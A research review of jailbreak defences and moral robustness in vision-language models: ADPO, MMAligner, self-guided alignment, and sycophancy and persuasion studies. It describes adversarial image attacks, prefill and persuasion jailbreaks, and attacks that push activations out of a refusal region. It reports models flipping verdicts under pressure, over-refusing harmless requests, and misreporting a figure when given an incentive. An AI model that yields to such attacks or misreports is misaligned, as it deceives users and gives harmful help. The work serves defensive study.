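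Adversary-aware DPO (ADPO) builds an attack into preference tuning. Weng and colleagues first tried it on LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B, using 200 harmful image-request pairs and 500 ordinary instructions. The preferred answer to every harmful request was the same one-line refusal, and the rejected answer complied.

Training starts with a search for the worst small change to each harmful image. For an image $m$, a question $q$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the search looks for

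$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid m+\delta,\,q).$$

The algorithm, projected gradient descent, computes how each pixel affects the probability of the harmful answer. It moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises this probability, trims the total change back to the allowed size, and repeats.

The next step is to build a reference model that answers safely under attack. Weng and colleagues trained a copy of the model to refuse when it received the altered image $m+\delta^*$. A second loss term, with an adjustable weight, kept it answering the 500 ordinary instructions. The resulting model, $\pi_{\text{AT}}$, takes the place of the usual frozen reference in DPO:

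$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ADPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m+\delta^*,q)}{\pi_{\text{AT}}(y_w\mid m,q)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid m+\delta^*,q)}{\pi_{\text{AT}}(y_l\mid m,q)}\right)$$

The model in training receives the altered image, while the reference receives the clean one. To get a low loss, the model must favour the refusal under attack more strongly than the reference does without an attack. Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and the reference's log-probability for the refusal exceeds that for the harmful answer by a margin of 4. If the attacked model's margin is only 1, the bracket is $0.1\times(1-4)=-0.3$ and the loss is about 0.85. If its margin rises to 9, the loss falls to about 0.47. The search runs again in every training iteration, so each attack is fitted to the current model.

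The table gives attack success rates for three of the five attacks that Weng and colleagues tried. The first optimises a single image to work with every request, and the second optimises a separate image for each request. Both use the model's weights. The third combines text jailbreak prompts with related pictures, without access to the weights. The last column gives the score on LLaVABench, a set of 60 ordinary questions about images, where higher is better.

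| Model and training | One image for all requests | One image per request | Text jailbreak with picture | LLaVABench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, none added | 64.5% | 84.0% | 42.0% | 59.5 |
| supervised | 19.0% | 76.0% | 27.1% | 53.6 |
| DPO | 12.0% | 33.0% | 9.6% | 54.4 |
| DPO with robust reference only | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.4% | 47.7 |
| DPO with attacked images only | 7.5% | 8.5% | 9.1% | 51.6 |
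| ADPO | 5.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 48.2 |
| LLaVA-1.6, none added | 33.5% | 48.5% | 56.2% | 66.8 |
| supervised | 6.5% | 22.5% | 34.2% | 58.6 |
| DPO | 2.0% | 7.0% | 27.1% | 59.1 |
| DPO with robust reference only | 0.0% | 8.5% | 2.4% | 50.5 |
| DPO with attacked images only | 0.5% | 3.5% | 21.3% | 58.2 |
| ADPO | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.4% | 50.9 |

Supervised fine-tuning hardly protected LLaVA-1.5 against images optimised for one request at a time, whereas ADPO stopped nearly all of these attacks. Most of ADPO's gain on text jailbreaks seems to come from the reference model. On LLaVA-1.6, the robust reference model alone cut the success rate of these jailbreaks to 2.4%, while using attacked images in the DPO loss without that reference model left it at 21.3%. Weng and colleagues think the robust reference model helps the trained model recognise harmful meaning even when it comes from the text.

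Some of the benefit could come from the robust reference's extra round of training on refusals. Weng and colleagues report no run in which the reference had the same extra round without the attack. The LLaVABench scores fit this explanation, since the two versions with the robust reference resisted text jailbreaks best but also lost the most ability on ordinary questions.

That loss was large, with ADPO lowering LLaVA-1.5's score on LLaVABench by about 11 points and LLaVA-1.6's by about 16. LLaVA-1.6's score for reading text in images also fell, from 500 to 433 out of 1,000, but scores on MMStar, a multiple-choice test, barely changed. Adversarial fine-tuning often makes models much worse on unaltered inputs, and this problem is also the starting point for *AdPO*, a separate method with a nearly identical name.

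In the published version of their study, Weng and colleagues replaced the one-line refusal with reasoned safety answers written by GPT-4o. LLaVABench scores recovered to 57.7 for LLaVA-1.5 and 64.8 for LLaVA-1.6, and attacks with one image per request still succeeded at most 1.5% of the time. Training on a single stock refusal had therefore caused much of the loss in ability.

The tests also covered three newer models. On InternVL2-8B, attacks with one image per request succeeded 65.5% of the time before tuning, 33.5% after DPO and 9.0% after ADPO, so the near-zero results on LLaVA don't hold for every model. The search also slows training. An iteration on LLaVA-1.5 took 227 seconds with ADPO and 45 seconds with DPO.

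ADPO's best results come from tests that closely resemble its training. The training attack and both white-box test attacks use the model's gradients to alter images, and all three take their requests from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. The training set also included images that showed requests as written text or as pictures made by an image generator, and another test uses the same methods. Text jailbreaks are the clearest example of a test attack unlike those used in training.

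Weng and colleagues also tried to defend against text attacks by searching for harmful changes to activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes an input. This worked less well than changing pixels. On LLaVA-1.6, text jailbreaks succeeded 24.9% of the time after training with the activation version of ADPO and 8.4% after training with the pixel version.

The ADPO experiments did not include persuasion or prefilled answers. Testing prefills matters because ADPO may work mainly by making the model unlikely to start complying, and a prefill skips that step. Training with recovery examples is meant to address this weakness.

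### Moving activations across a refusal boundary

Zhang, Li and colleagues argue in *MMALIGNER* (August 2026) that a vision-language model keeps the refusal mechanism it learned from text, but that harmful requests with images produce internal activations that fall short of triggering it. They therefore train the model to move those activations into the region that triggers refusal.

Finding that region takes two measurements. At one layer of the language model, the researchers subtract the average activation for safe text requests from the average for harmful text requests that the model refused. This gives a direction, $\hat{d}$. They then take 20 safe requests with images and push their activations along $\hat{d}$ until the model refuses. The median push needed is the boundary, $\tau$. For any request $x$ with activation $e(x)$, the signed distance past the boundary is

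$$b(x)=\langle e(x)-\mu,\ \hat{d}\,\rangle-\tau,$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation for safe requests with images. A positive $b(x)$ means that the request falls inside the refusal region. For harmful requests with images, training minimises the average of

$$0.5\,\log\bigl(1+e^{-b(x)}\bigr)+0.05\,\max\bigl(0,\,b(x)\bigr)^2.$$

The left-hand term pulls a request into the region, and the right-hand term stops it from going so far that it could ruin the model's ability to write sensible text. For a single request, the two terms balance when $b(x)$ is about 1.2, just past the boundary. Training alternates between this loss and another that keeps the activations for safe requests close to their original values.

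Without the pull into the region, average refusal on the main test was only about 41%. Without the limit, refusal was 100%, but the average score on MMBench, a test of general ability, fell from 70.7 to 68.4. Halving the weight of the limit lowered that score to 63.8, which is hard to reconcile with the smaller drop from removing the limit completely.

Zhang and colleagues trained four models on 200 prompt pairs from MM-SafetyBench and tested them on three categories of attack from JailBreakV. "Template" prompts place a request inside a ready-made jailbreak text, "FigStep" prompts show the request as text in an image, and "Persuade" prompts include arguments for it. The table shows refusal rates averaged over the four models.

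| Method | All three categories | Persuasion only |
|---|---|---|
| none added | 43.0% | 61.5% |
| supervised, on the same data | 52.7% | 80.8% |
| tuning the connector only | 71.7% | 78.0% |
| four methods that adjust activations at inference | 67–81% | 75–92% |
| supervised tuning, then DPO (simplified DREAM) | 87.2% | 80.5% |
| tuning on stock refusals, including to safe prompts | 99.4% | 100% |
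| MMAligner | 98.5% | 100% |

MMAligner far outperformed both supervised fine-tuning on the same data and the methods applied while the model runs. Training on stock refusals did slightly better than MMAligner, but it also taught the models to refuse ordinary requests. MMAligner lowered average scores on two general tests by less than two points, and the models refused at most 3.3% of a set of harmless requests. These results don't cover harmless requests that look dangerous, which are the hardest test of over-refusal.

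The perfect persuasion score appears to be based on only 13 prompts, since almost all the percentages in that category are multiples of 1/13. A model that fails on one in five such prompts would still refuse all 13 about 5% of the time. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision already refused 92% before any tuning, so its gain is one prompt. The overall average also gives this small category the same weight as the much larger set of templates, on which MMAligner's refusal rate for LLaVA-1.5 was 90%.

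The persuasion prompts were also fixed in advance. *JailBreakV* (2024) generated jailbreaks for text-only models, kept the ones that worked on the most models and added images. Such prompts can be strong, but nobody rewrote them after MMAligner refused. A person trying to persuade a model can change the argument, and experiments that train models on persuasive dialogues come closer to that situation.

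The definition of refusal was also generous, because the judge model counted an answer as a refusal if it only described the image or gave generic information without fulfilling the request. This is reasonable for measuring whether the tuned model gave harmful help, but it doesn't show that the tuned model recognised the request as harmful. In published examples, the tuned LLaVA-NeXT responded to two harmful requests by describing the picture.

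Zhang and colleagues also attacked MMAligner with full knowledge of how it works. In one attack, they pushed activations back out of the refusal region while the model ran. Between 0% and 30% of answers were coherent and harmful, depending on the model, and Qwen2.5-VL had the highest rate. In another, they altered the image to cause the same shift, and at most 5% of answers were harmful. All these rates are multiples of 5%, so each probably comes from about 20 requests.

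The image attack used only ten search steps, and it tried to move the activation instead of directly raising the probability of a harmful answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the attack signal weakens as it passes back through the language model, connector and encoder. Yet Weng and colleagues' attacks sent the signal back through the same components in an undefended LLaVA-1.5 and succeeded 84% of the time. The low figure may partly reflect a weak search, and a stronger image attack on MMAligner would help test this.

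### Training a reasoning model on its own guided answers

In self-guided safety alignment (November 2026), Yousaf and colleagues had LLaVA-CoT write its own training answers. The method does not search for attacks.

For each unsafe request, the original model first writes its reasoning after a short safety warning. In a second run, it rewrites that reasoning to explain why the request could be harmful, and in a third, it writes an answer based on the new reasoning. The original model responds to safe requests without any guidance. The researchers then use supervised fine-tuning to train the model on all the results, about 4,000 items.

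Yousaf and colleagues removed parts of this process to see which ones mattered. The table gives results for LLaVA-CoT. Attack success is the average over FigStep and a small version of JailBreakV, and over-refusal is measured on the MMSafetyAware benchmark.

| Source of the training answers | Attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| no added tuning | 58.1% | 45.1% |
| own answers without guidance | 51.4% | 48.5% |
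| own answers after a safety warning | 40.5% | 54.0% |
| with guided reasoning as well | 29.9% | 53.6% |
| with guided reasoning and final answer | 1.7% | 57.5% |
| a stronger model's answers | 2.8% | 82.0% |

Guiding the model's reasoning made it safer but was not enough to make the final answers safe. Most of the drop in attack success came only when the researchers also guided the final answer. FigStep attacks succeeded 2.0% of the time with three separate runs, but 61.5% of the time when the researchers put both guides into a single run.

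Over-refusal rose only moderately on MMSafetyAware, but in that test the model judges whether a harmless request is safe, and a wrong "no" counts as a refusal. On MOSSBench, which consists of actual requests, LLaVA-CoT's over-refusal rose from 16.3% to 54.3%. The method did especially badly on pictures where something like a prohibition sign discourages the dangerous act. The model trained with it refused 71.8% of harmless requests about such pictures, compared with 62.0% for the model trained on a stronger model's answers.

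The guide for final answers starts each answer with one of ten stock refusal openings. In effect, the researchers use prefills to produce safe training answers. The tuned model may therefore depend on those openings, so a test that prefilled a harmful start would be especially informative. Yousaf and colleagues did not report such a test or try attacks adapted to their method.

### Tests that differ from training

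A low attack success rate after any of these methods shows robustness to the attacks the researchers ran. It is evidence about other attacks only if some of the tests differ from what the model was trained on, and results on such tests vary widely.

Lu and colleagues compared two ways of defending LLaVA against altered images. The first, Robust CLIP, uses an image encoder trained to withstand small pixel changes. This did little to make the model refuse requests it could read in an image. FigStep attacks, which draw the request as readable text, succeeded 34% of the time, down from 36%. Lu and colleagues' own method trains the connector to produce similar outputs for clean and attacked images, and also trains the language model against attacks. It reduced FigStep's success rate to 4%, but attacks using images related to the harmful request still succeeded 16% of the time, down from 32%.

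MMAligner raised the average refusal rate from 24% to 75% on SaLAD, a benchmark of everyday safety situations that was not used in its training. The rate was 99.8% on unseen requests from MM-SafetyBench, the benchmark that supplied its training data. MMAligner's intended scope excludes harms that exist only in the image, because a model never trained to refuse something in text has no refusal mechanism to reactivate.

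The gap between test sets was even wider with self-guided alignment. After tuning, LLaVA-CoT gave harmful answers to 1.3% of the attacks in the small JailBreakV set and 30.0% of the questions in BeaverTails-V, where the rate had been 61.8% before tuning.

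## Tests of moral judgement under pressure

The training experiments so far mainly measured refusals. In *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?*, Liu and colleagues instead tested the moral verdicts of 23 models under five kinds of pressure.

### Five kinds of pressure

The scenes come from Moralise, a set of 2,566 image-text pairs with no AI-generated pictures. Each pair belongs to one or more of 13 moral topics, such as harm, loyalty or justice, which are grouped into personal, interpersonal and societal domains. The wrongdoing is conveyed by the text in some pairs and by the picture in others. The models reply with one letter, which stands for either "morally wrong" or "not morally wrong".

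A model is morally robust on a scene if its original verdict $\hat y$ stays the same under every perturbation $P$ that does not change the moral facts, so that $\hat y_P = \hat y$. The flip rates below are averages over the 23 models and the three domains.

| Perturbation | What the researchers did | Verdicts flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | added an invented cultural, historical or legal background to the text | 42.5% |
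| Prefill | began the model's answer with the opposite verdict | 62.8% |
| User denial | told the model it was wrong, up to five times | 59.1% |
| Text in the image | wrote the invented background on the picture | 24.7% |
| Symbols | put a tick or a cross in a corner of the picture | 12.5% |

The overall average was 40.3%. Denial takes place over five turns, so a model fails if its verdict after any of them differs from its first one. In a run with ten denials, most flips came in the first two rounds, so stopping at five probably missed few of them.

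The persuasion and image-text tests used the same invented backgrounds, so they are easy to compare. Moving the words from the prompt into the picture reduced their effect by about two fifths. Liu and colleagues think this happens because vision-language models give more weight to language than to visual evidence. Poor vision may protect some older LLaVA models, but it is unlikely to explain the drop for a newer model like InternVL3.5-14B, which flipped 63% of the time when the background was in the prompt and 29% when it was in the picture.

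### Models with different weaknesses

A model that resists one kind of pressure may give way easily to another.

| Model | Persuasion | Prefill | Denial | Text in image | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 37.2% | 89.7% | 78.1% | 30.5% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.1% | 67.0% | 55.8% | 27.3% | 7.7% |
| InternVL3-38B | 48.1% | 64.0% | 13.9% | 24.5% | 6.6% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 63.3% | 5.3% | 31.5% | 28.5% | 5.5% |
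| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 22.1% | 48.4% | 96.8% | 7.2% | 0.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 36.0% | 63.2% | 16.8% | 13.5% | 11.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 36.5% | 59.6% | 89.8% | 28.1% | 7.4% |

InternVL3.5-14B had the second-lowest average flip rate of all 23 models and hardly ever followed a prefill, but invented backgrounds changed its verdict more often than any other model's. A low average can therefore hide a weakness to one type of attack.

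Size alone is a poor guide to how a model will respond to a user who insists. Liu and colleagues warn that stronger models can be more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy, but the evidence is mixed. Within the Qwen2.5-VL family, the rate of flips under denial rose from 72% at 3 billion parameters to 88% at 32 billion. But it fell from 51% to 14% between the smallest and largest InternVL3 models, and from 97% to 17% in LLaVA-1.6.

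Newer models weren't reliably better. At all three sizes compared, InternVL3.5 flipped less often than InternVL3 under prefills but more often under persuasion and denial. At 14 billion parameters, the flip rate fell from 30% to 5% under prefills but rose from 48% to 63% under persuasion.

The differences between moral domains were small. Persuasion flipped 41% of personal verdicts and 45% of societal ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that societal verdicts are less stable because they rest on abstract norms, but the results for individual topics don't fit this explanation very well. Justice, a societal topic, had one of the lowest flip rates, at 34%, while reciprocity, an interpersonal one, had the highest, at 53%. Verdicts about harm flipped least often, at 30%.

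### What counts as a flip

The wording of Liu and colleagues' prefix limits what the prefill result shows. The prefix states the opposite verdict in a complete sentence and then begins a second sentence that introduces the answer, so the model has only a letter left to write. To keep its original verdict, the model has to contradict the words just before that letter, with no room to explain or retract them. The 62.8% figure therefore measures how often models stay consistent with prefilled text. It is weak evidence about whether they would recover in a longer answer, as they could when the start of a response to a harmful request is prefilled.

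The denial test has a related problem, because the follow-up message says that the answer is incorrect and then orders the model to give the opposite one. A model that complies may simply be following an instruction about which letter to print. Its compliance isn't good evidence that it was persuaded, though it is still a weakness in a system that people rely on for judgements.

The flip rates may also have a ceiling. For Qwen3-VL-2B, prefills and denial flipped exactly the same share of verdicts in 12 of the 13 topics, with rates from 73% to 90%. Two such different perturbations are unlikely to match that closely by chance. Perhaps each flipped every verdict it could, and in the remaining cases the model had already given the verdict that the perturbation pushed towards. If so, a model that starts with more mistakes has fewer verdicts left to flip, which makes comparisons between models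 less exact than they look.

Persuasion is harder to assess, because added context can be a good reason to change one's mind. Someone who objects to a man smashing a car window would probably stop objecting after learning that a child was trapped inside. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reviews psychology research showing that human moral judgements shift with how an outcome is framed and how closely the people involved are related.

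Liu and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-30B write the backgrounds, asking it for a time, place or culture that would reverse the morality of the situation. A background that succeeded would change the moral facts, which the definition of robustness rules out. One published example clearly fails to justify anything, since it describes a refugee as a thief in a scene where someone takes refugees' children away. But Liu and colleagues report no human check of the backgrounds as a whole, so an unknown share of the 42.5% may be reasonable revisions. Qwen3-VL-30B was also one of the models tested, and it changed its verdict in about half the cases when given its own backgrounds.

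The tests also lack a harmless control, such as a neutral sentence of the same length. The models always chose the most probable token, so random sampling can't explain the flips, but a small change of wording might. In *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), paraphrasing a scenario changed which option the text-only OLMo-3-7B judged right in 30% of cases, and in 20% it moved the model between an option that broke a moral norm and one that didn't. In another text-only study, *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), changes to the answer format and instructions flipped more verdicts than changes to the story did. Some of the flips in the vision tests probably come from the same general instability.

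### Prompts that try to restore the verdict

Liu and colleagues also tried three defences that need no training. A system prompt telling the model to follow its safety policies and ignore misleading instructions restored 21.6% of flipped verdicts. Telling the model to restate the inputs, look for manipulation and disregard it restored 31.1%. Asking the model to review its answer and correct any ethical violation restored the most, 37.6%, and was especially effective against prefills.

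Even that last figure may overstate how well the defence works. There are only two possible verdicts, so a model that has flipped once restores its original answer if it flips again for any reason, and a request to review the answer encourages it to flip. Liu and colleagues don't report how often the same request changed verdicts that had survived the pressure, which would show whether it makes models more careful or just more likely to change their answers.

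### One round of disagreement

*Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (Rabby, Papon and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler test on 13 models, including several available only through an API. Each model judged an image, and then the user disagreed without offering new evidence. The model saw the image again and had to give a verdict with a one-line justification.

Rabby and colleagues took 1,264 images without captions from Moralise and 600 from MM-MoralBench, which was first called M3oralBench. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built MM-MoralBench from 116 short descriptions of wrongdoing used in psychology. GPT-4o wrote ten variants of each description, an image generator drew the scenes, and a speech bubble gave the main character's words. Each scene of wrongdoing has an acceptable version that differs only in the speech bubble. Rabby and colleagues chose images that they considered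 understandable without accompanying text, but the correct verdict on the MM-MoralBench images still depends on the words in the speech bubble.

Open-weight models flipped 33.5% of their verdicts on Moralise and 42.9% on MM-MoralBench, compared with 7.3% and 16.4% for proprietary models. Without Qwen-VL-Max, the proprietary averages fall to about 4.7% and 8.6%.

Rabby and colleagues describe most flips as moving from "morally right" to "morally wrong". These are the model's verdicts on the scene, so the flips made it stricter and weren't necessarily mistakes. The table shows selected results on Moralise, with the last two columns calculated from the published totals.

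| Model | All verdicts flipped | "Not wrong" verdicts that became "wrong" | "Wrong" verdicts that became "not wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-38B | 65.6% | 82% | 10% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 47.9% | nearly 100% | 0% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 40.9% | 100% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 27.0% | 95% | 1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 10.9% | 4% | 18% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 3.6% | 4% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.5% | 2% | 4% |

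LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B was also more likely to move towards strictness, since it reversed all of its lenient verdicts and only a third of its strict ones. Most of its flips in the published totals were towards leniency because it had initially judged 89% of the scenes morally wrong. Qwen3-VL-32B was more likely to move towards leniency.

After the disagreement, two of the smallest models called nearly every Moralise scene morally wrong: 99.9% for Qwen2-VL-2B and 97% for Qwen3-VL-2B. Rabby and colleagues treat this as a collapse to one label, and the models hardly seem to have reconsidered the images.

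GPT-4o had a very low flip rate, but a user who disagreed with it could often have made it drop a correct judgement. The share of Moralise images on which it gave no clear verdict rose from 22% to 45% after the disagreement, and such answers don't count as flips. It went from a correct verdict to something else on 264 images but reversed its verdict on only about 32, so most of those changes were to no clear verdict.

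### Errors introduced and errors corrected

Since a model's first verdict can be wrong, changing it is sometimes an improvement. Rabby and colleagues therefore report two further rates. The error introduction rate (EIR) is the share of initially correct verdicts that the model abandons, and the error correction rate (ECR) is the share of initially incorrect verdicts that it puts right:

$$\text{EIR}=\frac{\text{correct, then incorrect}}{\text{correct at first}},\qquad \text{ECR}=\frac{\text{incorrect, then correct}}{\text{incorrect at first}}$$

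A high ECR means little by itself, because with two labels a model that reversed every verdict would score 100% on both measures. InternVL3.5-38B came fairly close to this on Moralise, with an EIR of 61% and an ECR of 72%, so it changed its answer almost as often when it was right as when it was wrong. Qwen-VL-Max was more selective, with an EIR of 17% and an ECR of 50%, although some of its corrections may have come from images on which it had first given no verdict.

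Disagreement lowered every model's accuracy on Moralise but significantly raised the accuracy of four models on MM-MoralBench. Higher accuracy on MM-MoralBench did not always mean better judgement. Qwen2-VL-2B improved from about 33% to 50% by judging every scene morally wrong, which is correct half the time on a balanced set. Even after the disagreement, most models scored below 50% on this benchmark, which is worse than random guessing.

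Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, made a similar comparison on nine models, using text-only questions. They told each model that experts or most people favoured one answer, without giving reasons. On factual questions, the models corrected 40% of their wrong answers when the nudge was helpful and abandoned 32% of their right ones when it was misleading. On moral questions, both figures were 37%. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can't distinguish good moral pressure from bad.

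However, the models' accuracy on those moral questions before any nudge was 50.3%, no better than chance, and even GPT-4o scored only 48.6%. If a model's answers are unrelated to the benchmark's labels, whether a nudge counts as "helpful" is effectively random relative to those answers, so the two rates should be about equal. The result shows that empty endorsements easily change the models' moral answers, but it is weaker evidence that models would fail to distinguish good advice from bad on questions they can answer better than chance.

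### How much the wording matters

InternVL3.5-38B flipped 66% of its verdicts on Moralise after one disagreement when Rabby and colleagues tested it, but only 15–19% after up to five denials when Liu and colleagues did. Unlike Liu and colleagues, Rabby and colleagues removed the captions and asked for a justification, and they also worded the disagreement differently. Nobody has varied these one at a time, so it isn't clear which caused the gap. Flip rates evidently depend on the test as well as the model, so a single figure for a model's "sycophancy" could be badly misleading.

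When Rabby and colleagues replaced the strong disagreement with a suggestion, Qwen2-VL-7B flipped on 1.5% of images instead of 23%, and three other models didn't flip at all. However, this test used only 130 images, compared with 1,264 for the strong version. Flips were also rare, between 0% and 6%, when four models judged 100 everyday photographs with no obvious moral content. An ordinary street scene is easy to judge "not wrong", so the models may have flipped less because the verdicts were easy, not because moral subjects make them sycophantic.

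Rabby and colleagues got better results from prompting than Liu and colleagues did. Their structured prompt tells the model to rely on what it can see, and to go through the action, the intent and the consequences before giving a verdict. With it, the flip rate fell from 27.0% to 0.7% for Qwen3-VL-2B on Moralise, and from 61.0% to 2.2% for InternVL3.5-38B on MM-MoralBench. But the user's message also said that disagreement should not affect the verdict unless the image supports it. Real users who want a different answer are unlikely to add that, so part of the improvement may come from weaker pressure. The prompt also raised Qwen3-VL-8B's flip rate on MM-MoralBench from 6.7% to 15.0%.

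Their other remedy has the model judge five new versions of the image, such as slightly cropped or rotated copies, without seeing its earlier answer or the user's objection. A clear majority decides the verdict. This lowered InternVL3.5-38B's flip rate on Moralise from 65.6% to 7.0%, and the remaining flips reflect the model's own inconsistency. However, a user who has noticed a real mistake can't explain it to the model.

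### Moral choices in text and in pictures

A model's moral choices can also change without pressure from a user, just because a dilemma is shown as a picture. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* tested this with Moral Dilemma Simulation, a program that draws dilemmas in the style of a sandbox video game. Researchers can change one feature at a time, such as the number of people at risk or whether the person deciding would benefit.

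Six models received the dilemmas in three forms. In text mode they got a short description. In image mode they got a picture of the scene with the description written in it. In caption mode they first described the picture and copied out its text, then decided using only what they had written. If the extra detail in the scene were the main problem, caption mode should have been about as disruptive as image mode.

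Models' moral choices usually differed between modes. In dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, most models' choices in text and caption mode depended on how many people would be saved and how many would die. Llama-3.2-90B chose to act about 10% of the time when acting would save one person and cost ten lives, and about 60% of the time when it would save ten and cost one. In image mode, it acted 30–35% of the time regardless of the numbers. LLaVA-1.6-34B acted in about 10% of cases in text mode and nearly all cases in image mode.

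Images also weakened the models' tendency to avoid acting for personal gain. When the person deciding stood to benefit, LLaVA-1.6-34B's odds of acting fell by about 16% in text mode but rose by about 60% in image mode. In image mode, Llama-3.2-90B similarly lost its tendency to avoid harming one person as a means of saving others.

All six models could copy the text in the images with more than 95% accuracy, so failure to read it is unlikely to explain the difference between caption and image mode. But some of the difference may come from the extra step in caption mode, where the model writes the problem down before deciding, rather than from vision itself. Having the model describe the picture and then decide with the picture still in view would help to separate the two effects.

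The findings about social groups are harder to interpret. In text mode, models strongly preferred saving humans over animals and children over older people, and also favoured women over men and the poor over the rich. Nearly all these preferences shrank towards zero in image mode. The researchers treat this as a loss of moral judgement, which seems fair for the preference for humans over animals but much less obvious for the preference for women over men. In a separate experiment, the characters' attributes explained 95% of Qwen3-VL-8B's choices in image mode, compared with 58% in caption mode. These figures are shares of a total, so the increase could have occurred simply because the number of lives mattered less.

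Qwen3-VL-32B was more consistent than Qwen3-VL-8B across the text, caption and image modes, and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept responding to the number of lives at stake. However, Gemini often refused to answer in text and caption modes but almost never did in image mode, and it favoured personal gain more often than the other models in all three.

### Before and after preference tuning

All three vision studies tested finished models, so they show that training has not produced steady moral judgement, but not whether preference tuning made it better or worse. Finding that out would require testing the same vision-language model before and after preference tuning, with the same perturbations. No published study appears to have done this. The nearest evidence comes from text-only models.

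*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) compared models after supervised fine-tuning and after preference tuning with DPO, without putting them under pressure. DPO made the models more likely to save the larger group. It also moved two OLMo 2 models towards reasoning from rules and duties, but the smaller Instella 3B towards reasoning from consequences.

A reinforcement learning experiment in *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) came closer to testing pressure by rewarding a model for its own moral arguments. After training, the model's answers changed less when the researchers reordered the material. But it still sided with whoever told the story about as often as before (44.0% of the time, compared with 45.3%), and it accepted the user's framing more often (7.5%, up from 5.2%).

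Reblitz-Richardson made the most direct comparison, measuring how often a model acts against its own moral judgement. In one scenario, a hospital employee must report the average waiting time, which is 38 minutes, but the hospital gets a bonus that protects her job if the figure is below 30. OLMo-3-7B judged that she should report the true figure, but when placed in her position, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs.

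Each scenario has a twin without the incentive. Let $p_D$ be the probability that the model gives to the wrongful option when it acts, and $p_J$ the probability when it judges someone else in the same position. The effect of pressure is

$$E=(p_D-p_J)-(p_D^{\text{twin}}-p_J^{\text{twin}}).$$

Subtracting the twin removes any difference that comes only from asking the model to act instead of judge. Across 586 scenarios, OLMo-3 had an $E$ of 0.015 after supervised fine-tuning. DPO had no detectable effect, changing $E$ by −0.001 (95% interval −0.006 to 0.005). Reinforcement learning then added 0.004, which may only reflect more confident outputs. The test could have detected a large effect, since ordering the finished model to take the wrongful option moved its choice by about 0.5.

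Even without an incentive, OLMo-3 leaned slightly more towards the wrongful option when acting than when judging, and DPO widened this gap from 0.021 to 0.033. The change is small but unlikely to be noise.

The rest of the training recipe seems to matter more. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Ai2's Tulu 3 start from the same pretrained weights, yet $E$ was 0.028 for Meta's model and 0.001 for Tulu 3. Tulu 3 already showed no effect after supervised fine-tuning, so DPO can't have removed it.

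These incentives are part of the situation, whereas the vision studies mostly used claims, orders or objections. Reblitz-Richardson included 40 scenarios in which a user pushes back without new evidence, but 34 of them put no measurable pressure on OLMo-3. The finding that DPO made no difference is therefore very weak evidence of how DPO affects a model's response to a user who keeps arguing.

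## Experiments with persuasive arguments

The vision tests of moral judgement relied mostly on invented backgrounds and flat denials. People have many other ways of changing someone's mind, which persuasion studies try to cover more systematically. Most of these studies take a list of strategies from social science, have a language model write an argument for each one, and count how many requests the target model then grants or how many answers it changes.

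### Persuasive jailbreaks

In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) set the pattern for these experiments using text requests. They collected 40 persuasion techniques from psychology, communication, sociology and marketing, and grouped them into 13 strategies. The techniques include logical argument, endorsement by an authority, compliments and threats. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to reword a harmful request using a given technique, then had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of the target model's reply from 1 to 5. An attack counted as successful only if the reply scored 5.

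In the first test, GPT-3.5 refused 42 harmful requests when they were stated plainly but often answered versions reworded to be persuasive. Logical argument and authority worked best, succeeding with more than 60% of prompts for some kinds of request, while threats worked poorly. In a second test, persuasion succeeded on at least 92% of 50 requests against Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

The 92% figure is a poor measure of how often a single argument works, because the attack could use all 40 techniques ten times, for a total of 400 prompts per request. Against the two Claude models of the time, the attack failed on every request in three rounds.

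Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested persuasion on much newer Claude models, using one reworded text prompt for each of 7,826 harmful requests. Persuasion succeeded on 3.00% of the requests with Opus 4.8, 0.42% with Fable 5 and 7.63% with Fable 5.1. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the reply harmful.

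The rise in attack success from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is hard to explain away. Fable 5 often returned no text, which can't count as harmful, but among the persuasive prompts that each model answered, the success rate still rose from 0.7% to 9.5%. Franco also used a newer model to write the attacks on Fable 5.1, and it may have been more persuasive. However, success rose much less under tree search, an attack that keeps rewriting a prompt in response to the target's replies, going from 9.7% to 12.1% of answered prompts. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would show whether the change of attacker explains the rise, but Franco has not done this.

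Other models do much worse. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) tested six persuasion techniques in Bengali, Hindi, Marathi and Punjabi. For requests about physical harm, the average success rate was 46.8% on Llama-3.3-70B and 46.1% on GPT-4o-mini. Both models are considerably older than the Claude models Franco tested, so language alone can't explain the difference.

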